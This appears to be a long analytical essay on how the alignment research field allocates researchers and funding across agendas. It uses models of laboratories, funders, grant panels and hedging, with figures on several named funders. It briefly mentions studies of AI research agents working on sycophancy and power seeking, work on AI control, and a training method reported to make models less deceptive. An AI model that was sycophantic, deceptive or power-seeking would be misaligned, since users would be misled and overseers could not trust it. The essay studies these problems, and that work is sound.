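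It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree. In August the agents used a newer model, began from detailed proposals instead of vague directions, and read a shared survey of the literature first. Any of these could have made different starting points matter less. The August result is also less likely to be luck, because there were seven runs of each kind.

Shared reading may be the main reason researchers converge on the same methods. For sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same published approach, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dominant literature. Agents did switch methods when another scored better. If everyone reads the same survey, giving each person a different starting point may not keep them on different methods for long.

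Chen and colleagues also conclude that how widely agents explore doesn't correlate with how well they do, because diversity fell slightly during the runs while scores rose. This is weak evidence, since the best score so far can only rise during a run. Their more informative test of novelty let agents train a method only if a judge model rated it sufficiently surprising. On two faults, the best scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. In a separate behavioural audit, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

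Search agents working in parallel do better when they start with different queries. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes agents that begin with almost identical queries, find overlapping evidence and fail together. Generating many possible first queries and choosing a varied set raised scores by five to seven points on questions that need several steps of reasoning, with the same amount of computing. The score counts a group as successful if any of its agents finds the right answer. Kitcher measures a field's success the same way, and both measures assume that somebody can recognize the right answer.

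Extra randomness didn't replace planned differences in the tests in *Beneath the Diff* (2026). Agents that improved code by repeated trial and error made slightly more random proposals but didn't pursue more varied ideas. Between half and two-thirds of their apparent gains also disappeared on fresh tests. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a research agent periodically splits into several copies that keep its files but not its earlier conversation. The copies explore separately, and the agent continues from the one with the best score. Across thirteen long research and engineering tasks, this beat a single continuous run with the same computing budget. A research field can't copy this procedure unless it has a score for choosing the best branch.

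### Matching a portfolio to the people

A planner who aims only for variety may assign people work they can't do. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to spread ideas across a community while keeping each one suited to its recipient. The "Align" in the name of their method, DivAlign, refers to the fit between a researcher and an idea, not to AI alignment.

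They started with 95 AI researchers in five subfields other than AI safety. A language model used each person's publications from 2018 to 2022 to write a profile of their past work, the tools they had built and the problems they had left open. It then suggested five research directions for that person and scored each one. The score, A, averages three judgements on a scale from 0 to 1: whether the researcher could carry out the work, whether they could engage critically with the literature, and whether they would learn something new.

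DivAlign then builds the community's portfolio one person at a time. At each step it selects the remaining researcher and idea with the highest value of

A − λρ

where ρ is the idea's similarity to the closest idea already in the portfolio, and λ, set at 0.2, is the penalty for repetition. Suppose a researcher's best idea has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.70 to something already chosen. Its value is 0.66. Another of her ideas with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.40 has a value of 0.68, so it wins. She gives up a little fit to avoid duplicating a colleague's work, but never receives an idea from outside her own list.

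Xu and colleagues measured repetition by each idea's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the portfolio. When every researcher received their best-fitting idea, the average similarity was 0.663. DivAlign lowered it to 0.608, while the average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. In a pilot with 24 people, the average fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594 when the ideas were scored against other researchers. Ideas aren't interchangeable between researchers, but each researcher seems to have several that fit well.

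When Xu and colleagues used a more capable model to suggest ideas and gave everyone their best one, the ideas became more alike, with nearest-neighbour similarity rising from 0.663 to 0.689. They think a stronger model may tend to produce polished versions of the most likely themes. Duplication also grew with the size of the community. If alignment researchers increasingly ask the same few models what to work on, they could end up on the same topics without copying one another.

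The figures for fit are less solid because they rely on a language model's scores. When a second model scored the same ideas, the two rated the same idea best for only 29 of the 95 researchers. Keeping 99.9% of the fit may therefore partly reflect a scorer that can't tell a person's five ideas apart. Sixteen human experts preferred DivAlign's portfolios to a simpler system's suggestions for breadth, distinctness and quality, but they didn't judge fit, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

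DivAlign also treats different wording as a sign of different research. In alignment, it is more useful to know whether two agendas would fail for the same reason, since dissimilar proposals may share a fatal assumption. The method gives each researcher one idea without accounting for how many people the idea needs, so it would be a poor way to build a team of ten.

### Shared lists and public plans

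Researchers can coordinate without a planner if they can see what others are doing, and lists of open problems are a common tool for this. *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety* gathers many of these lists for people who want to contribute but don't know where to start. It mostly leaves out ideas from before 2024, and its compiler wants to add estimates of each project's length and difficulty.

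Such lists suggest work for newcomers but don't show what others are already doing. According to *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, no existing resource combines research questions with live progress on each. The post proposes a regularly updated database of interventions that would include the number of people working on each.

The most valuable entry in a list of open problems is the number of people working on each one. If ten readers each pick at random from a list of ten problems, they cover 6.5 of them on average. If the compiler marks the taken problems once, after five readers have chosen, and the other five avoid those, the ten cover about 7.7 on average. If each reader signs up before the next one looks, they cover all ten. Someone also has to remove the names of people who have stopped or never started, because their problems look taken and may get nobody.

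An organization can publish a roadmap of the problems it intends to work on so that others can plan around it, but the roadmap is only useful to them if the organization announces when it drops something. OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend four years on an automated alignment researcher was partly such a roadmap. By late 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team and listed the company's public alignment agenda as "None", though it noted that the researcher Boaz Barak offered his personal views. OpenAI still had several safety teams at the time, but outsiders who had left automated alignment research to the company would have needed to know that its plans had changed.

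Public plans can also attract people to the work they describe. If a respected laboratory says it will spend three years on an agenda, some readers will see a reason to go elsewhere and others will see an endorsement. A laboratory that wants readers to go elsewhere could also say which promising work it doesn't intend to do. Funders sometimes give the same information in their grant calls.

### Talks between laboratories

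Laboratories that plan separately can each choose sensibly and still produce a bad split overall. Suppose the 100 researchers in the two-approach example are divided equally among several laboratories, and each director works out the best split of her own staff while ignoring the other laboratories.

| Laboratories | Split within each | Split across the field | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
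| Ten of 10 people | 10–0 | 100–0 | 0.50 |
| Five of 20 people | 15–5 | 75–25 | 0.70 |
| Two of 50 people | 30–20 | 60–40 | 0.73 |
| One joint plan | 55–45 | 55–45 | 0.74 |

Two large laboratories lose almost nothing by not talking to each other, because each is big enough that it needs to divide its staff among several approaches anyway. Ten small laboratories lose a great deal, since each correctly judges that its ten people are too few to divide. The directors can fix this without merging or accepting orders if they tell one another how many people they have on each approach and then decide one after another.

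Outsiders can't easily supply these numbers, as the conflicting counts of OpenAI's safety staff show. A company may hesitate to publish its own count for fear of revealing hiring plans or inviting criticism, but it could share the figures privately with other laboratories. However, this would leave out academics and independent researchers, who are among the most able to take up neglected work.

An agreement also creates the risk that one laboratory leaves an agenda to another that quietly abandons it, so nobody works on it even though both directors think it is important. If both laboratories keep a few people on the agenda, they duplicate some work but avoid this risk.

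Under such an agreement, as Kitcher described it, people who want their community to reach the truth should accept in advance that they may be among those who have to work on the inferior theory. This is easier to accept before anyone knows who will be chosen, and much harder for someone who already has a laboratory, a reputation and five years' work on the favoured theory.

### When the planner is wrong

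When ten researchers choose their own agendas, their mistakes are separate, whereas one planner's mistake affects all ten. Suppose only one of ten agendas will work, and the planner assigns two researchers to each of the five she rates highest instead of one to each of the ten. The field then covers the right agenda only if it is among those five. If each researcher picked an agenda at random, at least one would pick the right one 65% of the time, so the planner does better than random choice only if her top five include it more often than that. With 100 researchers, random choice almost always covers the right agenda, and by this measure dropping any agenda can only do harm.

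A planner can still help by dropping nearly hopeless agendas, or by concentrating people where teams need a critical mass. She does the least damage when she uses her ranking to decide how many people each plausible agenda gets, without cutting any to zero. The two-approach example showed that the field then loses very little, even if her ranking is backwards.

Having several planners limits the damage. Suppose each of five organizations has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing the agenda that works. If they judge independently, all five dismiss it about 0.24% of the time, compared with 30% if they agree on one ranking. Real organizations share staff, reading and advisers, so the risk that they all dismiss it is somewhere in between. Sharing headcounts doesn't increase that risk much, but agreeing on which agendas deserve work might.

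### Work that people did not choose

The coverage calculation assumes that assigned researchers care as much about their work as people who chose it, though they may care less. It also assumes that one person is enough to make an agenda succeed. The table drops both assumptions. In its model, one of the ten agendas can work, and each researcher on that agenda has some independent chance of solving the problem. The last column gives the share of her usual chance of success that an assigned researcher must keep for assignment to do as well as random choice.

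| Chance that one researcher on the right agenda solves it | Ten who choose at random | Ten assigned to different agendas, with full effort | Share that assigned researchers must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 10% | 96% |

If anyone on the right agenda could easily solve the problem, assigning people to different agendas is worthwhile even if it makes them substantially less enthusiastic. But if each person has only a small chance of solving it, two people on the same agenda are nearly as useful as two on different ones, and a 5% loss of effort cancels the gain from assigning them. Alignment is probably closer to the second case, although the comparison would change if an agenda needed a critical mass of researchers or had rapidly diminishing returns.

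A planner also doesn't have to move everybody. When ten people choose freely among ten agendas, three or four on average duplicate someone else's choice, and they can move while the rest keep their first choice. She can ask for volunteers, who will probably lose the least by moving, or let each person who has to move choose among the empty agendas. Those who move should be free to change the work once they start, since a vague direction worked better than a detailed plan for the agents in the April experiment.

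## How funders fill gaps or create them

A funder can't tell researchers what to work on, but it can choose which projects to pay for. It can also notice gaps more easily than most researchers can, because people working on many agendas apply to it. It can back several approaches at once and support work that people would otherwise avoid because it earns little credit or leads to few jobs. How much a grant improves the spread of effort depends on what researchers and other funders would have done without it.

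### What ten salaries buy

Suppose a funder in the two-approach example pays ten researchers to move from the better approach to the weaker one. If all 100 are on the better approach, the move raises the field's chance of success by about 0.12, from 0.50 to 0.61. If the split is already 66–34, the move adds about 0.01. If the split is already the best one, 55–45, the move lowers the chance by about 0.008.

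Funders who don't talk to one another can each overestimate their own effect. If three funders see everyone working on the better approach and each moves ten people to the neglected one, each expects to add 0.12. The first ten people add that much, but the second ten add 0.07 and the third 0.04, so together they add about 0.22 instead of 0.35. If one funder pays for exactly the people another was about to support, the neglected approach gains nobody, and the grant only frees the other funder's money for something else.

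### Researchers who leave when the money arrives

Displacement happens when other people leave an approach because a funder has entered it. Suppose the 100 researchers are prize-seekers who have settled at 66–34, and a funder pays ten of them to move to the weaker approach and stay there. Each person on that approach now has a 0.0061 chance of winning the prize, against 0.0084 on the better one. Researchers the funder isn't paying therefore leave the weaker approach until the split is back at 66–34, and the funder has paid ten salaries without changing the split. To hold the field at 55–45, it would have to pay all 45 people on the weaker approach, and the field's chance of success would rise by only 0.01.

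Displacement does less harm if the funder brings in ten new people instead of moving existing ones. If nobody else reacted, the split would become 66–44 and the chance of success would rise by about 0.022. If prize-seekers reacted, the split would settle at 72–38 and the chance of success would rise by about 0.015.

When approaches need a critical mass, a funder can instead draw people in. In the version of the example where each approach needs 40 people, a laboratory of 13 was enough to start a lasting move to the neglected approach. A funder that pays 13 people to move there can likewise stop paying once others have followed. If it moves only ten, each has a 0.0047 chance of the prize there and would have a 0.0055 chance by going back, so they return when the money runs out.

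Both calculations assume that people move freely in response to small differences in their prospects. Alignment researchers have mentors, tools and half-finished projects that keep them where they are, so displacement is probably slower and less complete than in the model. Displacement may be stronger among newcomers, who have less to give up. A funder could check for it by counting the researchers on an agenda whom it doesn't pay, before and after making a large grant.

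A large grant can also reduce effort on the agendas its new staff leave. Resolution, for example, wants 40 to 80 staff, which may be more than the combined headcount of all the theoretical agendas whose size Arb Research could estimate. If it hired mainly from those agendas, it could leave several small ones with no researchers. It would do much less harm by hiring mathematicians who have never worked on alignment.

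### Who has the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates giving by thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, a platform where donors fund projects in public.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 232 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | not given |
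| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | not given |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 88 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 0 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | not given |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 144 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 20 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the thirteen funders' 2025 total and about 54% of what they expect to give in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The figures also cover much more than alignment research. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving's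 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding together at $168 million. The two sums may use different definitions, but they suggest that alignment research got a small part of the money.

Some of the funders in the table share donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also pays $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn pays the rest. Both men are backing the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026 to coordinate donors.

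Advisers overlap too. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times and will evaluate applications for the new platform. Nate Soares has also done both. Manifund lists the head of the Transformative AI Fund among the platform's evaluators. It also lists the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme.

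An applicant's chances depend more on whether funders judge independently than on whether their money comes from the same donor. Three organizations with one donor still offer three chances if their staff reach their own conclusions, but applying to a second donor adds little if both donors follow the same advisers.

Funders also create gaps by leaving. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many to individuals. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, partly because of what its managers called institutional friction over grants to individuals and some other recipients. The Transformative AI Fund replaced it, and BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had made more than 1,200 small grants by November. People who needed a salary in 2025 still had fewer places to apply. In a neighbouring field, Coefficient Giving decided in February 2026 to wind down its forecasting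 fund while a call for proposals was under review. It had warned applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it would probably support fewer projects than it had announced.

Small agendas are the most exposed to individual funding decisions. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, citing public statements by him that it found objectionable. Arb counted at most ten people working on his agenda, natural abstractions, so one funder's view of one person can change the agenda's prospects.

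### How each funder chooses

Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the technical safety team's active and passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, staff write up how important, neglected and tractable an idea is, then pitch it to people who could carry it out. In passive grantmaking, they process incoming proposals and help draft calls for more.

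Active grantmaking suits neglected work best, because there may be no one applying to do it. But it takes more staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is its main constraint. The funder has sped up by shortening its investigations and requiring active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

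Coefficient Giving's recent technical grants are concentrated on a few teams. They include $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which it credits with pioneering work on AI control. Arb estimated that 5 to 50 people worked on control in total. Two grantmakers recommended the Redwood grant, so a couple of people can do more to change the size of an agenda than hundreds of researchers choosing their own projects.

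Calls for proposals reach people the grantmakers don't know. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists research areas with suggested projects and asks for a short expression of interest first. The grant-listing site Granted AI puts the planned spending at roughly $40 million. By November 2026, Manifund's list of Coefficient Giving's open calls included capacity building and events but no technical research.

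The number of people who must agree affects which proposals get funded. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each likes a good conventional proposal 80% of the time, a good but unusual one 20% of the time, and a poor one 5% of the time. The table shows each proposal's chance of funding.

| Rule | Good and conventional | Good but unusual | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% | 5% |
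| Two reviewers must both agree | 64% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five is enough | nearly 100% | 67% | 23% |
| Any one of twelve is enough | nearly 100% | 93% | 46% |

A majority vote is very good at separating conventional proposals from poor ones, but it rejects almost everything unusual. Letting any one reviewer approve a proposal gets the unusual work funded, along with many poor proposals.

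The Survival and Flourishing Fund is closer to the last rule. In its "S-process" (simulation process), several recommenders each state how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how that value falls as the applicant gets more. The funder states in the same way how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to direct and values one applicant's first $200,000 at 10 units per dollar and anything more at 2, while another applicant is worth 6 units per dollar. The first gets $200,000 and the second $100,000. The method applies marginal value to organizations, but each recommender still has to judge how crowded the agendas are.

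The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants recommended by twelve people in three groups. Of the 88 grants, 33 had support from only one group. One group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, the fellowship that draws on other sciences, another recommended $12,000, and the third recommended nothing. A committee that needed all three groups to agree would probably have turned it down. MIRI's support was also uneven, with $1,561,000 from one group and $46,000 from another, but two of the six people in the group that recommended less, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves.

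Most of the money in SFF's 2025 round went to AI, about $29 million according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), but much of that was for policy and public communication. About $1.5 million, or 4% of the round, went to five recipients who mainly do theory: the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, Wentworth and David Lorell. That is still enough to matter to agendas with a handful of people each.

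The process has weaknesses. A recommender in an earlier round complained that reputations and relationships in the effective altruism movement strongly influenced the decisions. After the 2026 round, the fund's chief executive admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and the fund set up a panel of nine outside organizations to give non-binding opinions on disputed grants. If the fund usually follows those opinions, applicants with unusual proposals will have to convince one more group.

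Regranting gives individuals money to grant at their own discretion. Manifund does this, and its average grant in 2025 was about $41,000, compared with about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar system, with about 40 "speculators" who each have $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. An applicant needs to persuade only one of them. A regrantor can pay for someone to test an idea for a few months, but not for the team of 40 that an agenda may need.

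The Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, is a more conventional competition, with expert advisers. It invites researchers from all disciplines, so it reaches academics whom the alignment community's own advisers may never meet. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives typical awards of £50,000 to £1 million. About 7% of the 800-odd applications won money, and the average award was about £450,000. But the fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which could have held separate competitions. Pooling their money saves applicants time but replaces several judgements with one. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promises a second round.

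Companies' grants have favoured research on the risks of current systems. The leading developers set up a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes projects chosen from over 100 proposals, including studies of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or cause other large-scale harm. These tests help companies decide what to release, but they measure dangerous abilities and don't make models more aligned. The fund now appears to be winding down.

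The OpenAI Foundation may soon be a far larger funder. In June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety along with biological and cyber defence. By November it had not published a list of recipients or a way to apply. Other funders therefore can't tell which agendas it has covered, and some may hold back from funding work that it isn't supporting either.

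Donors can avoid some of this guesswork by sharing their plans. *Lightcone Commons* describes a platform where everyone ranks the grants they would like to see, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If a donor with $8 million and another with $2 million both want a $100,000 project, they pay $80,000 and $20,000, so neither gains by waiting for the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its process favoured but Tallinn's money did not cover, so that other donors can fund them. The fund also offers matching pledges, which an organization receives only if it finds outside donors. These pledges bring more money to well-connected groups, but a group whose agenda nobody else supports may never receive the match.

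### Writing for the judges

In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) explain why funders struggle to pick the best proposals. Researchers know more than the funder about how good their ideas are, but may not know what the funder hopes to see. They can therefore work on making a proposal better or more persuasive. The paper's example is Galileo, who offered the Doge of Venice a telescope he had improved but not invented, and hinted that the Doge could control its spread. A year later he named four of Jupiter's moons after the Medici family and became the Grand Duke of Tuscany's chief mathematician.

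Alignment researchers who see a funder's list of suggested projects can make their proposals more persuasive by describing their work as one of those projects. Some will only relabel their work, but others will change what they research. The funder may then take the many similar proposals as evidence that the field thinks the topic is important.

Time spent on proposals is also lost to research. In a 2019 mathematical model, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom treated grant competitions as contests and found that the effort applicants waste can be comparable to the value of the research the competition supports, especially when few can win. A small 2026 round at grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. If each applicant had spent a week on the proposal, the total would have been over 11 person-years, more than the roughly ten that $1 million pays for at $100,000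 per person-year. At half a day each, the total would have been little more than one person-year. Applying for a BlueDot rapid grant takes about 15 minutes.

Gross and Bergstrom's 2021 model explains why panels tend to prefer safe proposals even when every reviewer is honest. Reviewers of a proposal have to judge its likely results by their own beliefs, whereas reviewers of finished work see what the researcher found. Suppose a panel thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the researcher who wants to test it thinks the chance is 60%. If a result's value is how much it surprises the panel, calculated as log2(1/q) for a result to which the panel gave probability q, then finding the claim true is worth 3.3 bits and finding it false is worth 0.15. The panel expects 0.47 bits from the project, and the researcher expects 2.05. Both expect one bit from a question on which everybody thinks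 the odds are even, so the panel prefers that question while the researcher prefers her own.

A researcher may be overconfident, and a funding panel can't tell before the work is done. Funders can avoid this problem by paying for work after it is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. But prizes favour people who can afford to work first and be paid later. Gross and Bergstrom also argued in 2024 that funders reward results because they can't see how hard someone worked on a project that failed, so researchers who depend on results choose projects that are likely to produce some.

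A cheaper remedy is the partial lottery that Krakovna mentioned, in which the funder chooses at random from the proposals that pass a quality filter. Applicants then gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond what the filter requires. Carnehl and colleagues see both advantages and pitfalls in lotteries, and put more emphasis on grants paid in stages.

A lottery removes the panel's preference for safe work but not the applicants' own preference for it. Suppose the two-approach field is split 80–20 and has a 0.68 chance of success, and a funder can pay ten newcomers.

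| How the funder picks the ten | Split afterwards | Gain in the field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A panel picks only the favourite | 90–20 | 0.004 |
| A lottery among applicants who are split 80–20 | 88–22 | 0.014 |
| Only the neglected approach | 80–30 | 0.043 |

The lottery does over three times as well as the cautious panel, but a third as well as a funder who counts the researchers working on each approach. A funder could combine the lottery with this count by holding a separate draw for each approach and giving more places to the neglected one.

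### Paying for neglected work on purpose

Some programmes have looked directly for neglected ideas. Refine, the 2022 incubator, paid newcomers for three months and aimed to help them find funding to continue with their ideas. It was a weak test of whether an incubator can produce new agendas, because it had trouble recruiting people from varied backgrounds. PIBBSS had the same trouble but has lasted longer. Its 2025 recommendation for $1 million is evidence that some informed people value it, though $994,000 of that was a matching pledge that depended on other donors.

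AE Studio uses income from its commercial software work to pay for alignment ideas that it considers neglected. Its best-known result is self-other overlap, a training method that makes a language model's internal representations of itself and others more similar. In the company's experiments, this made models less deceptive. One promising technique is a reasonable return for a company that can afford failures, but the claim needs independent tests, which would also need funding.

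FAR.AI set out to develop projects too large for a university group and too far from a product for a company. One early success was an attack that beat a superhuman Go program in most games by exploiting a blind spot, which showed that very strong systems can have weaknesses that amateurs don't. By 2025 FAR.AI was well established. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for it, of which $676,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's preferences and $243,000 from three groups of real people. PIBBSS got nothing from the simulated recommender. Averaging favors organizations that many evaluators like moderately, so an organization that only a few like very much depends on those few to recommend it. FAR.AI now sits on the fund's advisory panel.

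Incubators often report how much money their graduates later raised. BlueDot's incubator claims more than $10 million for 50 participants, and Halcyon Futures, which seeds new organizations, claims $500 million in follow-on funding. Money raised is a poor measure for neglected research because it depends on what other funders already like. A better measure would be whether anyone besides the founder is working on the idea three years later, or whether the project published a clear reason for giving it up.

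### How many agendas to fund

More distinct bets are not always better. *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, a forum essay, argues for spreading resources over several theories instead of putting 90% of them into one, since any single theory has blind spots. But the essay also calls for criticizing the theories, measuring their biases, testing them in experiments and building software on them. That takes many people per theory, so the essay supports developing several theories well rather than giving every newcomer a new one.

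The number of agendas worth funding depends on how much work each needs before it yields anything. Suppose a field of 100 people can split equally among up to 20 agendas, only one of which can work. Each agenda has a ceiling of 0.1 and the same responsiveness as in the two-approach example, but the first five people on each only lay groundwork.

| Agendas funded | People on each | Field's chance of success |
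|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |

The best number of agendas to open is about five or six. If agendas needed no groundwork, it would be best to open all of them. The table also rests on the generous assumption that the twentieth idea is as good as the first. If funders reward novelty for its own sake, some applicants will invent strange proposals to get funded, and may stop reasoning soundly about the problem.

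Nanda, by contrast, thinks nearly every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get money. Following this rule has become cheap. Paying three people on each of Arb's roughly 70 agendas, at $200,000 a person, would cost $42 million a year, about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The rule would also save grantmakers time, since they would only have to judge whether a proposer is competent and has a plausible account of how the work helps, not rank the agendas against one another.

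His proposal also needs people, who are harder to find than money. Seventy agendas with three people each would need 210 researchers, about a third of the 2025 count of technical safety staff. If the groundwork for each agenda takes five people, three are too few to get any of them started. Nanda's rule works best for theoretical agendas on which one person can make progress alone. For an agenda that needs a team and a computing budget, a small grant keeps its proposer employed but may never show whether the idea was any good.

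## Commitment, hedging and the depth of each bet

A field can end up with too few people on every agenda even if no funder spreads its money too thinly. This happens when each team hedges by dividing its people among several agendas in case its favourite fails.

### Ten teams that all hedge

Suppose a field has ten teams of ten people and five agendas. Only one of the agendas can work, and nobody knows which. A team's chance of solving the problem through the workable agenda is

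0.2(3x² − 2x³)

where x is the number of its members on that agenda divided by ten. This is the S-shaped curve that Kitcher used for a whole field, applied to one team. Ten members have a 0.2 chance, five have 0.1, and two have about 0.02.

If each team commits to one agenda and two teams choose each, the field's chance of success is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If every team instead puts two people on each agenda, ten pairs work on the right agenda and the chance is about 0.19. A survey that counted researchers by agenda would show 20 people on each in both cases.

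| What the teams do | Who works on the workable agenda | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Each commits to one agenda, two teams to each | Two teams of ten | 0.36 |
| Each divides its people between two agendas | Four groups of five | 0.34 |
| Each commits to an agenda picked at random | Two teams on average | 0.34 |
| Each divides its people among all five agendas | Ten pairs | 0.19 |
| All ten commit to the same agenda | Either everyone or nobody | 0.18 |

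When every team covers every agenda, the field does about as badly as when all 100 people work on one. Splitting a team in two does very little harm, since five people already have half a full team's chance of success. The teams don't need to coordinate closely, because ten that commit to agendas at random do nearly as well as ten that divide the agendas among themselves.

A team that commits to one of the five agendas has a 4% chance of solving the problem, compared with about 2% if it covers all five. Hedging is still tempting for the team's leader, because any one agenda has an 80% chance of being unworkable. By covering all five, she is certain to have people on the right one and can say so afterwards.

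The loss from hedging depends on how the chance of success grows with the number of people on an agenda. Suppose the first person adds the most, and the chance is 0.2(2x − x²), where x is the number of people divided by ten. Ten people still have a 0.2 chance, but two now have 0.072, and the ten pairs together reach 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the committed teams. That figure assumes that pairs in different teams never repeat one another's work. If repetition makes each pair only as useful as one person, the chance is 0.32, which is only slightly below the committed teams' 0.36.

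A leader therefore has to judge which curve applies. Hedging is safer in theoretical work because a couple of people can begin it without much preparation. The newcomer in Nanda's example, who has to choose among ten researchers' rival views, has to make the same judgment about her own time.

Researchers also learn little when a thin effort fails. In the example, each agenda starts with a 20% chance of being the workable one. That chance drops to 19.7% if a pair tries the agenda and fails, and to 16.7% if a whole team does.

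### Why a field needs some stubborn people

A committed team will often have to continue despite poor results and colleagues who think it is wrong. Kitcher defends people who do this with an imagined case set in 1787. An experiment by Lavoisier shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the phlogiston theory to 51–49 in favour of his own chemistry, and every chemist changes sides at once. Kitcher argues that a monarch directing the research would have preferred some of them to judge the evidence less clearly and keep working on the phlogiston theory.

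A few chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to revive phlogiston in the 1790s. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long. Kitcher replies that it was no bad thing for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every last chance. Priestley turned out to be wrong, while du Toit, who held out for continental drift, was right. Their colleagues couldn't have told the two cases apart by how stubborn the men were, and in each case only a handful of people worked on the unpopular theory. The argument supports having a few holdouts, but it isn't enough to justify a large group persisting.

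Kuhn also thought that commitment speeds up ordinary research, and *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw, 2018) summarizes his reasons. Researchers who share a framework don't have to keep defending their basic assumptions, so they can concentrate on detailed problems. The framework's past successes give them some assurance that these problems can be solved. Their students learn from textbooks that take the earlier achievements for granted, so they start contributing sooner. Shared assumptions and quicker training help an alignment team too, but the argument from past success hardly applies, because no agenda has yet solved a problem comparable to aligning a system far more capable than people.

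The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further and defended tenacity, or sticking with a theory despite evidence against it, because a theory needs "breathing space" to develop. He and the philosopher Imre Lakatos discussed whether tenacity should have a time limit. According to Shaw, Feyerabend concluded that the reason for giving a theory breathing space holds at every stage of its development, so there is no point at which its supporters ought to stop. A field with plenty of time can tolerate a few people working this way, but the argument doesn't help a team that expects powerful AI within a few years and has to decide what to do next.

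Shaw also concludes from Feyerabend that models like Kitcher's wrongly assume people can predict the content of future research. If Shaw is right, nobody can be very confident about when an agenda should have produced results.

Simulations make the case for stubbornness more precise. Gabriel and O'Connor, in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026), use the same kind of model as Zollman's doctors, who share results about two drugs and gradually settle on one. They add confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. When a simulated scientist sees a colleague's result, she works out how likely she would have thought it, λ, and accepts it with probability

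λ^t

where t is the strength of her bias. If she thought the result had a 5% chance, she accepts it 22% of the time when t is 0.5 and 5% of the time when t is 1. When t is zero, she accepts everything.

Groups with more of this bias agreed on the better option more often, because stubborn members kept testing an option that the others would have dropped. This held for every kind of network that Gabriel and O'Connor tried. But the biased groups also took longer to agree, sometimes much longer, and the bias helped little when the better option was easy to identify.

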